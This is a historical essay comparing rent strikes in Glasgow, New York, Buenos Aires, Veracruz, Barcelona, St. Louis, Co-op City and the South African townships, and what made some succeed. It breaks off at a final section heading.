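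The shipyard workers' threat also depended on the rent strike. If tenants had paid the increase, there would have been no court case for the workers to stop work over. Lloyd George was already asking Nicholson to wait for a law, so the threat didn't give ministers the idea, but it probably made them hurry and may have won better terms. The strikers first asked for courts to set fair rents but later demanded pre-war rents, which they got, although Lansdowne said a flat freeze was also simpler to run.

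If the government could have built its ships without the shipyard workers, perhaps with AI, it would have had much less reason to give way so quickly. Keeping rent control seems to have depended less on their labour than winning it did. Clydebank's tenants kept it in the 1920s, when a depression had taken away much of the shipyard workers' bargaining power.

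## What decided the early rent strikes in New York, Buenos Aires, Veracruz and Barcelona?

Between 1904 and 1931, tenants in New York, Buenos Aires, Veracruz and Barcelona struck against high rents. Unlike Glasgow's strikers, who had the support of shipyard workers, they had no war effort to threaten. Only New York and Veracruz got a rent law within five years.

### New York in 1904 and 1908

In the spring of 1904, landlords on New York's Lower East Side, a district of mostly Jewish immigrants, raised rents by 20 to 30%. *The landlord as czar* (Joselit, 2013) notes that rent already took a quarter to a third of a family's income. Tenants who disliked their rent had usually moved to Harlem or Brooklyn, but now there was hardly anything to rent. The new Williamsburg Bridge alone had displaced 17,000 people in the district.

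Several hundred tenants refused to pay. Housewives led them, drawing on a boycott of kosher butchers that had brought down the price of meat two years earlier. They picketed landlords' homes and handed out cards in Yiddish and English asking people not to rent rooms in the struck buildings. Landlords never carried out the evictions they had threatened and, if the newspapers of the time are right, most landlords in the district went back to the old rents. Within a year rents were rising again.

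The next strike was better organised but did much worse. It began in late December 1907, during a depression, when landlords announced another increase of a dollar or two a month. The local branch of the Socialist Party advised the strikers, negotiated for some of them and represented them in court. Joselit puts the number on strike at several thousand, while Jacobin's *New York's Winter Rent Strike Inspired Generations* (2021) gives the popular figure of 10,000 families. Judges issued several thousand dispossess notices, which ordered tenants to pay or leave, and most of the strikers either paid the new rent or lost their homes. Joselit says several hundred won reductions. *Rent Strike?* (2020), an anarchist survey of past strikes by Editorial Segadores and Col·lectiu Bauma, says 2,000 families did.

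Joselit thinks the strikers' red flags and Socialist allies turned the press and the judges against them. The strikers also demanded more than in 1904, when tenants mainly wanted to keep paying the old rent. In 1908 many wanted a cut, of 18 to 20% according to the anarchist survey, or about $3 a month on a $16 flat. With at least 75,000 men in the district out of work, a landlord who agreed to a lower rent couldn't count on collecting it.

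### New York's rent laws of 1920

During the First World War, workers moved to New York while builders moved away from housing work. Spencer (2013), a historian of the city's tenant movement, reports that the vacancy rate for flats fell from 5.6% in 1916 to 0.36% in April 1920. Speculators bought buildings, raised the rents and sold them on, sometimes several times in a month.

A strike by at least 500 Bronx tenants in January 1917 collapsed after a judge ruled that 296 of them had no written leases and must pay or leave. From 1918, tenant leagues with close ties to the Socialist Party did better. In a typical settlement, the landlord got half the rent increase, and the tenants got repairs and a one-year lease.

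Spencer attributes this partly to the cost of eviction. A landlord who won in court still had to pay movers $10 to $12 a family, so clearing a building of 20 flats could cost $240. A rent increase of $1 a month on every flat would take a year to cover that, but some landlords in Brownsville, Brooklyn, wanted $5, which would cover it in under three months. The empty flats were probably the bigger worry, because evicted families moved in with their neighbours, picketed the building and often threatened anyone who came to rent there.

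Movers could also refuse the job. In September 1919 a Williamsburg landlord sent a marshal, fifty policemen and thirty movers to evict 450 striking families. The movers belonged to a union and would not touch the furniture once the women showed them their tenant league cards (Copeland 2000, *Down With the Landlords*). The landlord was willing to spend $6,000 on the evictions but failed three more times to find a crew. He settled for a third of the increase, which he would not have needed to do if he had had machines that could clear the flats.

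Elsewhere tenants suffered heavy losses even when they won. The Brooklyn Tenants Union beat the president of the local landlords' association after ten weeks, but by then 72 of the 192 striking families had lost their homes. Landlords also targeted organisers. One tried to evict a Mrs Zbinoski and her family over a rent rise of 50 cents, but said openly that he objected to her meetings.

Socialists claimed the leagues had up to 100,000 members. Spencer accepts 35,000, counting everyone who joined or actively supported a strike. Landlords took 96,623 families to court in 1919, so most of the families facing eviction cannot have been strikers. Many couldn't pay the rent demanded, or had landlords who wanted to replace them with tenants who would pay more.

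This was the height of America's Red Scare, and officials saw the rent strikes as revolutionary. In January 1920 the state assembly suspended its five Socialist members, several of them from districts with strong tenant leagues. In March a Brownsville organiser, Leo Gitlin, announced that 29,000 tenants were ready to stop paying on 1 May. Other Socialist tenant leaders later disowned him, but officials believed the threat. A Bronx judge told legislators that without a rent law the borough's Socialist vote would rise from 30,000 to 150,000. On 31 March the assembly expelled the five Socialists and, hours later, passed the first rent laws. On 1 May, 392 tenants were on strike, far fewer than Gitlin had announced.

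Other groups besides the leagues were also asking for a law. The Central Federated Union, which had 350,000 members and good relations with the city's Democratic government, complained that its members' wage increases were going to rent. It wanted judges to decide whether a rent increase was reasonable. New tenant associations, which were more middle-class than the leagues and firmly against rent strikes, lobbied for much the same thing.

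The April laws let tenants challenge an "unjust, unreasonable and oppressive" rent, but for increases of up to 25% the tenant had to prove this from figures that only the landlord held. One judge said he did not know of a single tenant who had done so. Another clause ended many leases on 1 October, which threatened some 60,000 households with eviction. In September the legislature met again and passed the Emergency Rent Laws, which made landlords justify any disputed increase with a statement of their income and expenses and sharply limited their right to refuse renewals.

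Copeland credits the 1920 laws mostly to the tenants and their leaders. Spencer gives more of the credit for the September laws to the municipal judges, who had thousands of postponed evictions about to fall due. There were few strikes that summer, so Spencer's account of September seems better. But the strikes, and the fear of a much larger one, had helped to produce the April laws, and the judges then had to deal with the faults in those laws.

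Judges settled on 8% of a building's market value as a reasonable yearly profit, so the owner of a $50,000 building could earn $4,000 a year. Some landlords arranged sales on paper to push up the value, and a price of $60,000 would have raised the permitted profit to $4,800. Tenants stayed on at the old rent while their cases waited, often for years. If the landlord won, the tenant owed the increase for the whole period, though many tenants moved out quietly before the hearing.

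Individual tenants could now lawfully do much of what strikers had done together. Strikes became rare, and the Socialist leagues had faded by early 1921. Owners challenged the laws in a series of cases (Fogelson 2013, *The Battle in the State Courts*), but in 1925 the laws were still in force and the courts were full of rent cases.

### Buenos Aires

In August 1907 landlords in Buenos Aires received sharply higher property tax bills from the city. They passed on the increase and added more, and many rents went up by over 30%. About 140,000 people, most of them foreign workers and their families, lived in some 2,500 *conventillos*, tenement houses let by the room. *Conflicto urbano, política y Estado en la era oligárquica* (Albornoz and Hora, 2026) traces the strike to one where a room's rent had jumped from 18 pesos to 25. The tenants refused to pay September's rent and demanded a 30% reduction,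 which would have lowered the new rent to 17.50 pesos, almost exactly what they had paid before.

*Tenant Mobilization and the 1907 Rent Strike in Buenos Aires* (Baer 1993) reports more than 750 buildings on strike by 1 October and nearly 2,000 by the end of the year, involving almost a tenth of the city's people. The usual figure is 120,000 strikers. A *conventillo* averaged 56 residents, so 2,000 buildings would hold about 112,000 people, and the usual figure must include children and any neighbours who kept paying. Albornoz and Hora say only that tens of thousands stopped paying at the peak, and they find that the strike was fading in November.

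Historians disagree about how the state treated the strikers. Poy's *A tale of two cities* (2021) describes attacks by the press and the state on strikers in both Buenos Aires and New York. Guzmán and Ill-Raga report mass evictions and blacklists. Albornoz and Hora, however, found that nearly all the Buenos Aires newspapers, including the Catholic ones, sided with the tenants. A senior judge told the lower courts to be lenient because tenants were withholding rent as part of a social conflict, not in bad faith. Landlords filed hundreds of eviction cases in September but failed to remove anyone. The mayor, Carlos Torcuato de Alvear, met the strikers before the owners and told the press that he sympathised with the strikers.

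Evictions began in October, and women fought them off with brooms and water. On 22 October a policeman shot dead a young worker, Miguel Pepe, at one of them. The city then inspected the striking buildings and warned owners that they could not re-let rooms after an eviction without making expensive improvements, which made strikers much harder to replace. The police chief, Ramón Falcón, went from building to building pressing owners to settle, sometimes for the full 30%. His men also arrested strike leaders, and the government deported anarchists under a law aimed at foreign agitators, including some who had taken little part in the strike.

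A rich landowner named Anchorena had already cut rents at one property by more than the strikers asked. He could probably have gone without the rent for a long time, so public opinion may have influenced him more than the loss of income did.

Anarchist histories generally call the strike a defeat. The Anarchist Library's *Tenant Organizing, Rent Strikes and the Workers Movement* judges it largely unsuccessful in its immediate aims, and Editorial Segadores and Col·lectiu Bauma say it failed to bring rents down. But at the time the anarchist newspaper La Protesta complained that tenants were holding dances to celebrate an "insignificant" 30% cut, which it had no reason to invent. Nobody seems to have compared the number of settlements with the number of evictions, however, and newspapers may have reported tenants' successes more often. Any gains came from individual landlords, and Argentina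 had no limit on rents until 1921.

### Veracruz and Barcelona

In the Mexican port of Veracruz, Herón Proal, a tailor and anarchist, founded a revolutionary tenants' union in early 1922. Prostitutes who paid high rents for their rooms were among the first to strike, and by some accounts more than half the city's people eventually joined. The strikers wanted lower rents and better housing. The state governor, Adalberto Tejeda, relied on workers and peasants for political support and was slow to move against them, but in July 1922 federal soldiers fired on the tenants, and the authorities jailed Proal and many of his followers. Estimates of the dead vary widely. The state passed a rent law in 1923, after the army had broken the strike at its height.

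Barcelona's strike began in April 1931, the month Spain became a republic. Rent took 30 to 40% of wages, according to Editorial Segadores and Col·lectiu Bauma, and strikers demanded a 40% reduction. The builders' branch of the CNT, Spain's anarchist trade union federation, set up an Economic Defence Committee to spread the strike. It also wanted the unemployed to pay no rent. Estimates of the number of strikers range from 45,000 to 100,000. The lower end is safer because most of the sources sympathise with the strikers and much of the original record was lost in the civil war.

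When officers evicted a family, neighbours often broke the door open and moved the family back in. Workers who had cut off a striker's water or electricity on orders in the morning came back in the evening to reconnect it. Some policemen started wrecking the furniture so they wouldn't have to return.

The governor, Oriol Anguera de Sojo, worked with the property owners' association to end the strike. The authorities outlawed the Economic Defence Committee and held strikers without trial, using a new law for the defence of the Republic. By December the strike was over and the tenants had not won their 40%. Guzmán and Ill-Raga attribute the harsh response partly to the fact that the authorities faced a challenge to the Republic as well as to landlords. Spain had had rent controls since 1920, but they evidently had not kept Barcelona's rents affordable for its workers.

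### Why New York's law lasted

| Strike | Strikers | Demand | Reply of owners and state | About five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1904 | Several hundred | Old rents | Most owners gave way | Rents higher, no tenant organisation |
| New York, 1907–08 | Several thousand | Rent cuts | Thousands of dispossess notices | No law, no tenant organisation |
| New York, 1917–20 | About 35,000, with active supporters | Smaller increases, leases, repairs | Evictions, expulsion of Socialists, rent laws | Rent laws still in force |
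| Buenos Aires, 1907 | Tens of thousands | 30% cut | Lenient courts, mediation, one killing, deportations | No limit on rents |
| Veracruz, 1922 | Perhaps over half the city | Lower rents, better housing | Army shootings and arrests | State rent law, passed in 1923 |
| Barcelona, 1931 | 45,000 to 100,000 | 40% cut | Arrests, ban on the strike committee | No general cut, civil war |

The size of a strike did not decide its outcome. New York had about 5.6 million people in 1920, so its strikers and their active supporters made up less than 1% of the city, a far smaller share than in Buenos Aires. Union support was not enough either. Barcelona's strikers had the backing of one of the strongest unions in Europe. The union that probably helped most in New York, the Central Federated Union, had rejected a general strike but could get a meeting with the mayor.

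Votes seem to have mattered more. In Buenos Aires fraud and violence corrupted elections and few people took part, so the mayor could be generous to tenants without any party needing to make it law. In Barcelona the CNT put up no candidates. New York's politicians thought they could lose seats over rents, and the Socialists had just won five assembly seats in the 1919 elections. *The great rent wars* (Fogelson, 2013) points out that upstate Republicans dominated the legislature that passed the rent laws, so this fear must have reached beyond the city. The clearest evidence comes from late 1925, a few months before the laws were due to expire. Tenant associations held rallies around the November elections, and 62 Democratic candidates and dozens of Republicans promised to renew the laws. The legislature renewed them the following February.

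Governments could punish radicals and still try to satisfy the tenants who had followed them. New York's assembly expelled the Socialists and gave tenants much of what they wanted on the same day, and Veracruz passed a law within a year or so of the shootings. This was harder in Barcelona, because an anarchist union was running the strike and any concession would have been a victory for it.

Housing was short in all of these strikes, including the ones that won no law, but New York's shortage became severe enough to affect people with influence. The Bronx judge who warned legislators about the Socialist vote had faced a 10% rent increase himself. The shortage was also the legal basis for the rent laws, which legislators had justified as an emergency measure, so its easing put tenants' protection at risk. From 1921 the city exempted new housing from property tax, which encouraged construction.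 By 1927 builders were adding nearly 80,000 flats a year, and 6.6% of the city's flats were empty.

Most of the new flats were too expensive for poorer tenants, who still needed protection. But in 1926 the legislature exempted flats that rented for more than $20 a room each month from the rent laws, and it later exempted cheaper ones. Each exemption left fewer tenants with a reason to defend the laws, and by 1928 tenant associations could put up only token resistance. The laws expired in 1929, according to MIT News, and New York did not bring back rent control until the Second World War.

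## What did American rent strikes win between the 1960s and Co-op City?

Tenants in Harlem, New York's best-known Black neighbourhood, began a large rent strike in late 1963, twenty years after rent control had returned to the city. Rent control limited what landlords could charge but did not make them do repairs, and many Harlem buildings had broken plumbing, rat infestations and no heat.

### Harlem, 1963–64

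Jesse Gray ran the Community Council on Housing from a storefront on 117th Street. In the winter of 1958–59 it organised a strike in fifteen tenements, but the strike faded as the weather warmed. By 1963 the civil rights movement was supplying volunteers and reporters. On 30 December, thirteen families from two buildings that had 129 housing violations between them went to court for not paying their rent. They produced three dead rats for the photographers, from a milk container, a paper bag and a newspaper (Jackson 2006, *Harlem's Rent Strike and Rat War*). The judge ordered them to pay their rent to the court instead of the landlord.

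Gray promptly claimed that 300 more buildings were joining. Gotham Center's *To Help People Learn to Fight* puts the strike at 225 tenements and more than 2,000 residents. That is about nine people per building, so probably only a few families in most buildings were withholding rent.

Mayor Robert Wagner endorsed the strikers' demands within a week of the court hearing. He promised to legalise rent strikes, raise landlords' fines and hire more inspectors, and in February he announced a "Million Dollar War on Rats" with 148 new health department staff. Gray also wanted more public housing. He asked supporters to post 2,000 rubber rats to the governor, Nelson Rockefeller, who said 52 arrived. In March more than 3,000 people marched through sleet in Albany, the state capital. Rockefeller met their leaders but offered only sympathy.

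Jackson thinks the tenants gained very little. They could stay in the same decrepit flats while paying their rent to the court. Even that was hard to win on the Lower East Side, where other organisers started a strike in January 1964. The tenants' volunteer lawyers there had to obtain inspections, official records and photographs for each case, and they lost about three cases in five. In one week that April, landlords won nearly fifteen cases, judges dismissed two and the parties settled one.

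In *Protest as a Political Resource*, Lipsky, a political scientist who had written his doctoral thesis on New York's rent strikes, offers an explanation of why protests could attract so much attention and win so little. He argues that poor people's groups have little to bargain with, so they need newspapers, civic groups and voters to pressure officials for them. Officials can then satisfy these onlookers without meeting the protesters' demands, by touring a slum with the press, repairing the few worst buildings, or commissioning a study that will outlast the protest. New York's housing agencies had special procedures for cases in the news. These helped the tenants concerned, but Lipsky points out that, without more money, they meant neglecting everyone else's complaints.

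The War on Rats fits his argument well. Jackson adds that it did not address the shortage of public housing, which had trapped many of the strikers in those buildings. From 1959 the city's Housing Authority had secretly favoured white applicants for a third of its low-income flats.

But Lipsky wrote only a few years after the strikes, too soon to see how tenants would use one of the laws that followed. Lawson and Johnson (2013), in *Tenant responses to the urban housing crisis, 1970-1984*, trace a 1965 New York law, Article 7-A, to the Harlem strike. It let tenants in a dangerous building ask a court to appoint an administrator, who would collect the rents and spend them on repairs and fuel. Few did so at first, because the administrator had to be a professional such as a lawyer or an architect, and the job paid badly. In 1974 the state allowed tenants to serve as administrators, and groups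 in the Bronx began using the law against their landlords.

They needed it because an ordinary rent strike could backfire. In the late 1960s landlords were abandoning an average of 38,000 New York flats a year. Withholding rent put no pressure on an owner who was already giving up on a building. It often made him leave sooner, and the tenants were left without heat even though they had saved a lot of rent. Some started spending the rent on heating oil and urgent repairs. By the mid-1970s this was the most common kind of rent strike in the city, and these tenants had found that they could sometimes run a building without its owner.

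### St. Louis, 1969

The landlord in St. Louis was a public housing authority that was nearly broke. The federal government had paid to build its flats and expected rents to cover the running costs. In 1968 the authority had $54.16 a month to spend on each flat and needed $57.38, which left it short by roughly $309,000 a year across about 8,000 flats. To close the gap, it had raised rents by 16 to 32% between 1965 and 1967, although nearly two-thirds of its tenants lived mainly on welfare. Some tenants spent at least 60% of their income on housing.

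Lee and Randall, in *The St. Louis Anthology*, describe how organisers went door to door, set up a council for each cluster of buildings and delayed the strike by a month until they were ready. Black women led much of it, including Jean King, who chaired the citywide committee. From 1 February 1969 the strikers paid their rent into a joint account, which held more than $140,000 by the end of April. The authority responded by suing 73 tenants for eviction and placing a lien on the overdue rent, which cut off the strikers' access to the account. Their lawyers then helped them collect rent outside the banks, while King told people to spend their rent money. Many used it to move out, and the empty flats added to the authority's losses.

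By October over 2,400 tenants had withheld more than $600,000, about twice the authority's annual deficit. The authority had been losing money even when everyone paid, and it threatened to close the projects and evict everybody in January. But a public landlord could not easily make thousands of poor families homeless, especially when the strikers had wide support. According to Fleishman, both the liberal and the conservative newspaper backed them, and Harold Gibbons, a leader of the Teamsters union, mediated.

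The strike ended on 29 October (Urban Review STL, *Fifty Years Since the St. Louis Rent Strike of 1969 Ended*, 2019). The tenants won rents capped at a quarter of their income, better pest control and security, and seats on the authority's board. For a family with an income of $160 a month that had been spending 60% of it on rent, the cap would cut the rent from $96 to at most $40.

The authority could not afford this alone. That summer King had told a Senate hearing that rents should depend on income, and Edward Brooke, a senator from Massachusetts, had supported the idea. The Brooke Amendment, part of the Housing Act of 1969, capped public housing rents at 25% of income, and federal subsidies rose to cover the difference. Congress later raised the cap to 30%. Lee and Randall give St. Louis's tenants much of the credit. Congress might have acted anyway, because other cities had built their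 public housing under the same federal rules and had the same problem. But King had put the proposal to senators while the strike was making the problem urgent. St. Louis seems a clear exception to Lipsky's pattern, since its tenants got money as well as sympathy. They got it because their landlord was going bankrupt and the federal government could pay.

Despite the cap, Pruitt-Igoe, a 33-tower project whose tenants had joined the strike that spring, came down in demolitions that began in 1972.

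### How some withholding became lawful

American courts had traditionally treated a lease as a transfer of land, so the duty to pay rent did not depend on repairs. Complaints about repairs were a separate matter, and a tenant who stopped paying could lose the apartment even if the landlord had let it fall apart.

In *Javins v. First National Realty* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this rule for city housing. The landlord of the Clifton Terrace flats was trying to evict tenants for unpaid rent, and the tenants offered to prove some 1,500 violations of the housing regulations. The court held that a lease for city housing contains a warranty of habitability, an implied promise to keep the home to the standard of those regulations. If the landlord breaks the promise, the tenant may owe less rent or none. For example, if a tenant withholds $200 and the court decides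 that the defects cancel 30% of it, the tenant owes $140 and can keep the flat by paying that.

Courts could make tenants pay into escrow while a case was pending. Tenants also needed protection from retaliation, because a landlord who lost a case over repairs could otherwise end a month-to-month tenancy without giving a reason. Lipsky observed that fear of retaliation kept tenants from protesting, and that the law in Washington did little to protect them. In 1968, in *Edwards v. Habib*, the same appeals court ruled that a landlord could not evict a tenant for reporting housing violations. Such protection still varies a good deal. *Tenant Union Law* notes that Missouri has no state law against retaliation for joining a tenant union.

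New York passed its own warranty of habitability law in 1975. Lawson and Johnson credit a new coalition of tenant groups that drafted bills and sent a few well-informed people to Albany every week. An older group, the Metropolitan Council on Housing, had called for a citywide strike against rent increases in 1970, but only several dozen buildings took part and legislators took almost no notice. Strikes had more influence on judges. In the council's "rolling rent strike", tenants refused to put rent in escrow, paid the landlord if they had to, and withheld the rent again the next month. As these cases crowded the courts, judges encouraged landlords and tenants to settle in the corridor, and increasingly accepted that rent was owed in return for services.

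These rules made it much safer to strike over a broken boiler, but not over a rent increase. No judge hearing a rent case could order the city to build public housing. Jackson argues that legalising the Harlem strike steered tenants into the courts and away from their larger demands.

### Co-op City, 1975–76

Co-op City's residents also had building defects to complain about, but they struck over the price. The development, in the north-east Bronx, has more than 15,000 flats and housed over 50,000 people. The United Housing Foundation, a non-profit developer with close ties to labour unions, built it under Mitchell-Lama, a state programme that gave tax breaks and cheap mortgages to developers who built affordable housing. Residents were shareholders who paid a deposit of $450 a room and then monthly "carrying charges" for the mortgage, upkeep and utilities. As Sammartino points out in *After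 the Rent Strike*, this was therefore not strictly a rent strike, though everyone called it one.

The developer had promised monthly charges of $22 a room. During construction, inflation, rising interest rates and probably corruption pushed the mortgage from $235 million to $390 million, according to *The Real Story of Co-op City*, a later article by Sammartino in Vital City. The residents had to cover the mortgage. Charges rose four times in five years, and in 1975 the state called for another increase, to $53.50 a room. A family in a four-room flat would pay $214 a month instead of the promised $88.

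In June 1975 the residents began giving their monthly payments to their own steering committee. It hid the cheques at secret locations, so New York could not seize them as St. Louis's authority had blocked a bank account. The foundation's leaders resigned from the board at once, leaving the state to manage the development. Courts ordered the strike's leaders to stop and fined them for contempt, but the strike lasted thirteen months.

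Lawson and Johnson say more than 90% of residents took part in the strike. Sammartino says about 80%, the same share Nader gave during the strike in *A Crisis Nearing Climax*, when he counted about 12,000 families. In an interview for the Center for New York City Affairs' *An Overlooked Bronx Tale Gets a Fresh Telling*, Sammartino says only that over 75% supported it. Eighty per cent seems the safest estimate. Lawson and Johnson say strikers withheld $25 million, which works out to about $160 a month from each of 12,000 families. For a four-room flat that is $40 a room, a believable figure because it falls between the charge first promised and the one the state wanted.

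### Why the state could not wait

The New York State Housing Finance Agency held the mortgage. It had raised the money by selling bonds and needed the residents' payments to pay the interest on them. Many landlords depend on residents' payments in a similar way, but the agency had lent $390 million to a single development where the borrowers all lived next to each other. If it had made 390 separate loans of $1 million, organisers would have needed 390 successful strikes to do as much damage.

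The timing made matters worse because investors stopped lending to New York City in 1975, and the city nearly went bankrupt that autumn. Another state housing body, the Urban Development Corporation, had almost collapsed the same year. If the Housing Finance Agency had missed a payment, investors might have charged the state higher interest on all its borrowing. An extra percentage point on $1 billion of new debt would have cost $10 million a year, on top of the unpaid charges. A lender using its own money would also have lost the charges, but it would have had no bondholders to reassure.

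On 10 May 1976 the agency won the right to foreclose. The Wall Street Journal urged the state to make an example of the strikers and predicted that they might give in after the first evictions. Some might have, but even at 20 flats every working day, officers would have needed 600 working days to remove 12,000 families. The agency would then have had empty towers and no charges coming in to pay its bondholders.

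### What self-management cost

Mario Cuomo, then New York's secretary of state, mediated a settlement in mid-1976 that gave the residents control of Co-op City. Charles Rosen, a former printer who had led the strike, became head of management. The state did not write off the debt, and it required the new managers to collect enough to pay first the mortgage and then all the running costs.

Rosen's team believed waste and corruption explained much of the trouble. They put a retired engineer to work on the plans for the power plant and a bus driver in charge of the broken laundry machines. But Richard Ravitch, a developer whom the governor had asked to examine the finances, found that such savings would hardly matter. He calculated that cutting costs by $1 million would reduce monthly charges by 14 cents a room. That looks too low, because if the average flat had four and a half rooms, saving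 $1 million a year would reduce them by about $1.20 a room. Even that was small compared with a charge of around $50.

In July 1977 the managers agreed to an increase that took charges almost to the level the residents had refused to pay two years earlier. Each household also had to add $50 a room to its deposit. In 1979 the residents voted the strike's leaders out. By January 1980 the state agency was asking for another large increase. Grad (1980) reported that more than 1,400 people packed a meeting about the increase and about construction defects that the state had still not agreed to pay for.

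Sammartino calls the victory pyrrhic. The residents won control of the buildings but no reduction in the huge mortgage, which was the main reason their charges were so high. As strikers, they could threaten the agency by leaving the mortgage unpaid. Once they ran the development, they were responsible for paying it, and failing to do so would put their own management at risk.

They did better in the long run. The state has since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on maintenance and repairing defects, which Vital City attributes partly to the strike and to fear of another one. The largest flats, with six and a half rooms, now cost at most $1,875 a month including utilities, far below ordinary New York rents, although the mortgage is bigger than it was in 1972. Vital City argues that the same fear helped discourage the city and the state from building affordable housing on that scale again,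 but it cannot have been what first stopped them, because Mitchell-Lama construction had ended in 1974, the year before the strike.

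## What happened when South African townships stopped paying a hostile state?

New York's housing agency needed Co-op City's payments to pay its bondholders, but the South African government could cover a much longer shortfall. It had to from 1984, when residents of black townships began withholding rent from local councils that they saw as agents of apartheid, the country's system of racial segregation and white rule. South Africans called this a rent boycott, but it was a rent strike because residents were refusing charges they already owed. By the end of August 1986, an estimated 300,000 families in 48 townships had stopped paying, according to *rent boycotts*, an article in the anti-apartheid bulletin Focus.

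### Councils that lived on rent

Apartheid regulations kept most shops and factories out of the townships. Black residents therefore worked and spent most of their money in white areas, where white municipalities taxed the businesses. In 1982 the government created elected councils, called Black Local Authorities, to run the townships. Polity's *Section A*, the historical part of a 1998 government White Paper, explains that these councils had no significant revenue base. Black residents could vote for the councils but not for Parliament, and few voted in the council elections.

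The Orange-Vaal Development Board, the state body that ran the small township of Tumahole, relied on rents for 65% of its income in 1983–84. Most of a typical "rent" was a charge for water, sewerage, roads and other services, which residents often did not get. Tumahole's residents had paid for sewers since 1979, but work on them began only in 1985.

### The Vaal in 1984

The Lekoa Town Council governed about 350,000 people in Sharpeville, Sebokeng and four other townships in the Vaal Triangle, an industrial area south of Johannesburg. Only 14.7% of voters had taken part in its election. Karen Jochelson's 1986 investigation for Work In Progress, a South African journal sympathetic to the boycotts, found that average rents in the Vaal had risen from R11.87 a month in 1977 to R62.56 at the start of 1984. That was over R10 more than anywhere else in the country. In June 1984 the council decided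 to raise rents by another R5.90, on the grounds that Vaal residents were the best paid in the country, although their average income per person was almost a fifth below the average for black people in South African cities.

Residents called a protest march for 3 September. Police shot dead three youths the night before. *Servicing the Nation* (Bennett, Mason and Schlemmer, 1986) reports that at least 60% of African employees stayed away from work on the day of the march. A crowd in Sharpeville killed the deputy mayor. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* counts 14 deaths on the first day of clashes and 90 by the end of the month, four of them councillors.

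Residents had meant to go on paying the old rent, as most of Glasgow's strikers did in 1915. They stopped paying altogether only after the council refused on 8 September to discuss the increase with church leaders. The council withdrew the increase ten days later, which might have satisfied residents in August, but they now blamed it for the deaths. In October more than 2,000 residents met and resolved to pay no rent in Sebokeng until the council granted their demands, according to *town councils rejected*.

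Police violence also started the boycott in Mamelodi, near Pretoria. In November 1985 about 50,000 people marched against high rents and the army's presence, with women at the front in the hope that police would not fire on them. Police killed 13 people, and as the crowd ran, people shouted to one another to stop paying.

### Summonses, evictions and employers

The Lekoa council issued 7,500 summonses, which most residents ignored. In Tumahole the residents' association helped hundreds of people defend their own cases, and the courts became overloaded. By August 1986 Lekoa had evicted 27 families in three townships, according to Work In Progress, while *rent boycotts* gives 200 for the whole Vaal Triangle. Even 200 would be less than 3% of the number of summonses. Despite a housing shortage, nobody in Sharpeville or Boipatong would move into an evicted family's house, and council police had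 to guard the empty homes.

Some of this solidarity came from fear. One Tumahole resident agreed to pay his arrears in August 1986 so that he could return home, and the day after he moved back somebody set the house on fire. Work In Progress counted the boycotts among the movement's victories but criticised young activists for enforcing some with beatings and killings. The number of people withholding rent therefore overstates how many wanted to.

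Most households did not save the rent they withheld. By 1986 each Vaal tenant owed over R2,000, nearly twice the area's average yearly income per person. Few could ever have repaid that, so the boycott could hardly end without a write-off.

Deducting rent from wages would have let the councils collect it without sending anyone into the townships. Lekoa asked employers to do this in 1985. The local Chamber of Commerce and Industry told its members that the order had no legal force, and most employers refused because they feared strikes, according to *struggle over local councils*. In April 1986 a minister introduced a bill to allow the deductions, but the main national business associations opposed it and the government withdrew it within a month. Wage garnishment works for the US government partly because American employers have little to fear from obeying. The South African government seems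 to have understood that employers feared strikes. When it introduced another bill on deductions in early 1988, it was also proposing to restrict the right to strike, according to *third year of rent boycotts*.

### Soweto from 1986 to 1988

In 1980, some residents of Soweto, the huge group of townships beside Johannesburg, refused to pay a rent increase. According to Seekings (1988), in *Why was Soweto Different*, this boycott seems to have collapsed after officials sent eviction notices and prepared to seize and sell household goods. The Soweto Civic Association had relied on a court case, which it lost, and it later admitted that it had failed to report back to residents. By the time of the larger boycott in June 1986, Soweto had street committees, which survived the state of emergency that the government declared that month.

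By the end of June, the council's income from rents and service charges had fallen from R9 million to R2.6 million. These seem to be monthly figures, because a loss of R6.4 million a month would total R115 million after 18 months, close to the R127 million deficit the Mail & Guardian reported at that point. The council drew R8 million from its reserves, enough to cover about five weeks of the lost income.

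On 26 August police fired on people resisting evictions in White City, a poor part of Soweto. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission puts the death toll at 24, and the civic association at 28. Attackers then killed a councillor and firebombed the homes of three others, and all the councillors fled the township.

The council took two years to find a more effective way to collect rent. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Enforcement Cripples Rent Protest* (1988) describes officials and armed police knocking on doors from 3:30 in the morning to ask for whatever money the household had. If people would not pay, workmen might take away their doors. Godfrey Monyai moved back in moments after his eviction, but burglars soon came through the open doorway and stole his television. Miriam Amanda, a mother of three who had stopped paying because the council would not repair her roof, pushed a chest of drawers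 across her doorway at night.

The council also gave tenants a reason to settle by selling two-room houses for about $150 to those who first paid their arrears. Its housing director said a buyer could resell one for $5,000. Someone who owed $350, as Amanda did, could get a house for a total of $500, a tenth of that resale price. Monthly rent receipts rose from about 20% to 80% of the amount due. Some of that money repaid old debt, so fewer than 80% of tenants may have been paying their current rent. Electricity payments stayed very low.

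Payment for electricity was harder to enforce. When the council cut off a house's power, young activists rewired the meter box. In Mamelodi, officials could not disconnect large areas without risking overloading power lines elsewhere. Soweto's council was spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on tamper-proof meter boxes, and its meter readers went out with a police escort.

### The Soweto Accord

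Escom, the state electricity company, did much to bring about a settlement. It spent nearly a year in private talks with anti-apartheid leaders and pressed the authorities to negotiate with them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Black Rent Boycott Fulfills Purpose* (1989). In October 1989 the provincial government met the Soweto People's Delegation, led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, and agreed in principle to write off the arrears. The delegation also wanted tenants to own their homes, better infrastructure, affordable service charges and a single tax base for Johannesburg and Soweto, which would let taxes on Johannesburg's businesses help pay for Soweto's services.

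The province, three township councils and the delegation signed the Soweto Accord in September 1990. It cancelled more than R500 million of arrears, according to South African History Online's *31 August 1990*. That is roughly R5,000 for each of the 102,000 houses Seekings counts in Greater Soweto in 1978. In return, residents agreed to end the boycott. The new tariff was a flat R55 per home, R23 for services and R5 for a community development fund.

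This was a real concession, because residents still had no national vote and the councils they had wanted to abolish still existed. The accord did not give them their houses or a common tax base, but it led to the Metropolitan Chamber, a forum where the civic associations and the official councils negotiated the future of the whole city. United Nations University's *Towards an interim local government* describes how the new municipal boundaries of 1995 joined townships to the rich white suburbs whose taxes residents had wanted to share.

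The state was less generous to other townships. As Soweto settled, a minister announced that the government would cut off their electricity to force residents to pay.

### How much the boycott achieved

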